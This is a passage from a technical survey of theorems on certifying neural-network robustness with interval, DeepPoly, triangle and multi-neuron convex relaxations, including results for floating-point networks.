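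Every other network fails too. A network with the right signs must output 0 at both −1 and 1, because its score is continuous and changes sign there. Somewhere in the network, an addition or a ReLU must therefore map different values to the same result. In the example, the values before the addition are (0, 1) for x = −1 and (1, 0) for x = 1. Their midpoint (1/2, 1/2) has the same sum, so it also gives an output of 0. No input produces this midpoint, but the box analysis includes it once x ranges over [−1/2, 1/2]. Mirman and colleagues show by induction over the network's operations that there is always an interval strictly inside [−1, 1] whose box bounds include 0, so the interval proof fails for some radius below 1.

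This doesn't contradict the positive theorem, because the order of the choices differs. If we fix the radius first, a network is easy to find. For a radius of 0.9, take

1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.9) − 10·ReLU(−x − 0.9).

On [−0.9, 0.9] both ReLUs are 0, so the box gives exactly 1. On [1.1, 2.9] the first ReLU ranges from 0.2 to 2 and the second is 0, so the box gives [−19, −1]. By symmetry, it gives the same bounds on [−2.9, −1.1]. The same design works for any radius α below 1 if the slope exceeds 1/(2(1 − α)). The required slope grows without limit as α approaches 1, so each such network fails at some radius below 1. The positive theorem has the same limitation, since a tolerance of δ uses up part of the margin near the decision boundary.

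Mirman and colleagues present the result as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. It is a weak explanation for benchmarks with a fixed radius, because they don't require certificates that reach the halfway point between two images with different labels. For a trained network, the theorem does mean that boxes lose some precision near a boundary at such a halfway point.

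According to the paper, the results also hold for monotone bounded activations, but not for activations such as the absolute value. With |x| as a built-in operation, the box rule for 1 − |x| is exact, but in the paper's preliminary experiments, networks with such activations were no easier to train or certify.

### Networks with one hidden layer

The second impossibility theorem covers a fixed radius, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The inputs are 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and the network must score exactly −1 or 1 at each of them. For any radius 0 < α ≤ 1, no such ReLU network, however many neurons it has, can classify ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of these points and be certified by interval analysis on the region of radius α around each one. Nine points are too many for α = 0.5, and 25 are too many for α = 0.1.

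The problem appears in a zigzag that connects ten such points with straight lines whose slopes alternate between 1 and −1. At each of the eight inner points the slope changes by 2, and the network can produce this change with a ReLU of weight 2 or −2 that switches on there. At the tenth point all eight are active, along with the one that set the initial slope. The true slope is 1 because the positive and negative weights nearly cancel, but interval analysis adds their absolute values and gets 17. The output box therefore has half-width 17α, so the proof works only for α below 1/17. Making some neurons switch on towards the left spreads this error over both ends, but by the theorem it grows with the number of points in every arrangement.

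A second hidden layer removes the difficulty. It can turn each ramp into a step that rises in the gap between two regions and then levels off. Every step is constant over each region, so the box gives exactly −1 or 1. In ordinary approximation theory, one hidden layer is enough, so depth matters more for box proofs than for representing a function. Mirman and colleagues also show that one hidden layer can classify any such data set robustly up to the halfway points if no box proof is required.

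### Which functions allow exact bounds

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, drop the tolerance δ and require exact bounds on every box. They study the functions that ReLU networks can represent exactly, which are continuous and consist of finitely many linear pieces. The table shows whether every function of a given kind has a ReLU network that represents it with exact bounds. The triangle relaxation encloses each unstable ReLU in the smallest convex shape around its graph, and a multi-neuron relaxation encloses several ReLUs of a layer together. DeepPoly here always uses the same lower line.

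| Bounds | Monotone, one input | Convex, one input | Any, one input | Monotone and convex, several inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | yes | no | no | no |
| DeepPoly | yes | yes | open | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open | no |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes | not covered |

Interval analysis handles increasing functions because a network can build them by adding up increasing steps. Each step is lowest at the left end of the interval and highest at the right end, so adding the steps' minima gives the true minimum of the sum, and likewise for the maxima. It fails on convex functions such as |x| for the same reason it fails on 1 − |x|.

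DeepPoly can bound ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) exactly. Over [−1, 1], its lower lines are both 0 and its upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1. It therefore gives [0, 1], while boxes give [0, 2]. DeepZ also gives [0, 1] on this interval, but over [−1, 2] the slopes of its strips no longer cancel, and its lower bound is −1/3 instead of 0.

Triangle bounds leave training more freedom than DeepPoly's. A convex function of one input with k bends needs k ReLUs, and each can switch on towards the left or the right. Triangle bounds are exact for all 2^k combinations, while DeepPoly's bounds are exact for only one network of this form. Baader and colleagues take this to suggest that training with tighter bounds could produce better networks if someone solved the optimisation problems that Jovanović and colleagues described.

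With two inputs, even the triangle fails on the larger of two numbers. A network can compute it as

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

For x and y between 0 and 1, the triangle's upper line for the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the maximum is 1. No finite ReLU network that computes the maximum avoids this problem. Any such network divides the plane into finitely many linear regions, so around some point on the diagonal x = y there is a small square in which each ReLU's input either stays on one side of zero or changes sign exactly on the diagonal. Within this square, Baader and colleagues reduce the whole network to a single ReLU without loosening the bounds, and the upper bound for that ReLU is too high for the same reason as above.

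The loss of precision is small in practice. For the simple network, the upper bound on a square of side s around the diagonal is too high by s/2, so the error shrinks as the square gets smaller. An analyser that treats max as a single operation avoids the loss, as the box rule for max pooling does. The theorem rules out bounds that are exact on every box, but the positive theorem still allows bounds within any tolerance above 0.

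### A limit for any single convex shape

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that enclosing neurons together, however many, is not enough to make convex bounds exact. They have formalised their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first layer

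u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5x2 − 0.5),
u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5).

The pairs (u1, u2) that occur fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 on this set. But any convex shape that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. An analysis that passes one convex shape from layer to layer, whether a zonotope or a general polyhedron, therefore can't prove a lower bound above 0.

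Multiplying the output weights by a large number can make the error arbitrarily large. Enclosing several consecutive layers together doesn't solve the problem unless the enclosure covers the whole network. For any fixed share of the layers below 100%, Mao and colleagues take a network with this error and insert layers between its two halves that leave their input unchanged. They add enough of these layers that no enclosure of that share can include layers from both halves.

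An analysis of an already trained network can gain precision by splitting the problem into cases. If it keeps the four on-off cases of u1 and u2 as separate polyhedra, it excludes the point (1, 1) and proves the bound of 1. AI2's bounded powerset uses the same idea, though its zonotope cuts are only approximate. Mao and colleagues prove that, under the stopping rules they assume, splitting with the tightest layer-by-layer bounds never needs more subproblems than splitting with single-neuron bounds, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer. Each subproblem takes more computation, and they leave practical algorithms to future work.

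They also show that for any network and any one input region, an equivalent network exists on which the tightest layer-by-layer bounds are exact. The added part clips the output to its exact range over the region, so one must know the answer in order to build it. They contrast this with the failure of single-neuron bounds on max(x, y), but clipping rescues those too. On the unit square,

1 − ReLU(1 − y − ReLU(x − y))

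equals max(x, y), and plain boxes bound it by exactly [0, 1]. The impossibility theorem of 2023 still holds, because it requires exact bounds on all boxes, including small ones along the diagonal where the cap at 1 has no effect.

Multi-neuron bounds have an advantage on the unclipped network y + ReLU(x − y). If the analysis encloses the ReLU together with both inputs, the output is linear over the enclosing shape, and its bounds are exact on every box. Mao and colleagues suggest that training with multi-neuron bounds may therefore work better than training with single-neuron ones. This suggestion calls for caution, because training with looser boxes has so far beaten training with every tighter method that researchers have managed to optimise.

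### Networks that compute with rounded numbers

All these theorems assume real numbers, and some of the constructions fail in floating-point arithmetic. For example, Baader and colleagues compute the minimum of two numbers with four ReLUs, and rounding gives a wrong result if one number is 1 and the other is tiny. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger version for networks that compute in floating-point arithmetic. For any function on inputs between −1 and 1, continuous or not, there is a floating-point network whose box bounds equal the exact minimum and maximum of the rounded function on every box.

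Exactness is possible because a computer can represent only finitely many inputs. The impossibility proof for three points requires the score to pass through 0 as it changes sign, but in floating point the score can jump from positive to negative between one number and the next. The theorem holds even for networks whose activation returns its input unchanged, because rounding supplies the nonlinearity. Over the real numbers, such networks could compute only affine functions.

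So for any robust classifier, there is a floating-point network that makes the same predictions and that boxes can prove robust. Hwang and colleagues published code for their construction, but like the original, it is not a training method. Their box rules also round to the nearest number and add in one fixed order, exactly as the network does, so the proof doesn't cover hardware that adds in a different order. Szász and colleagues demonstrated this gap.
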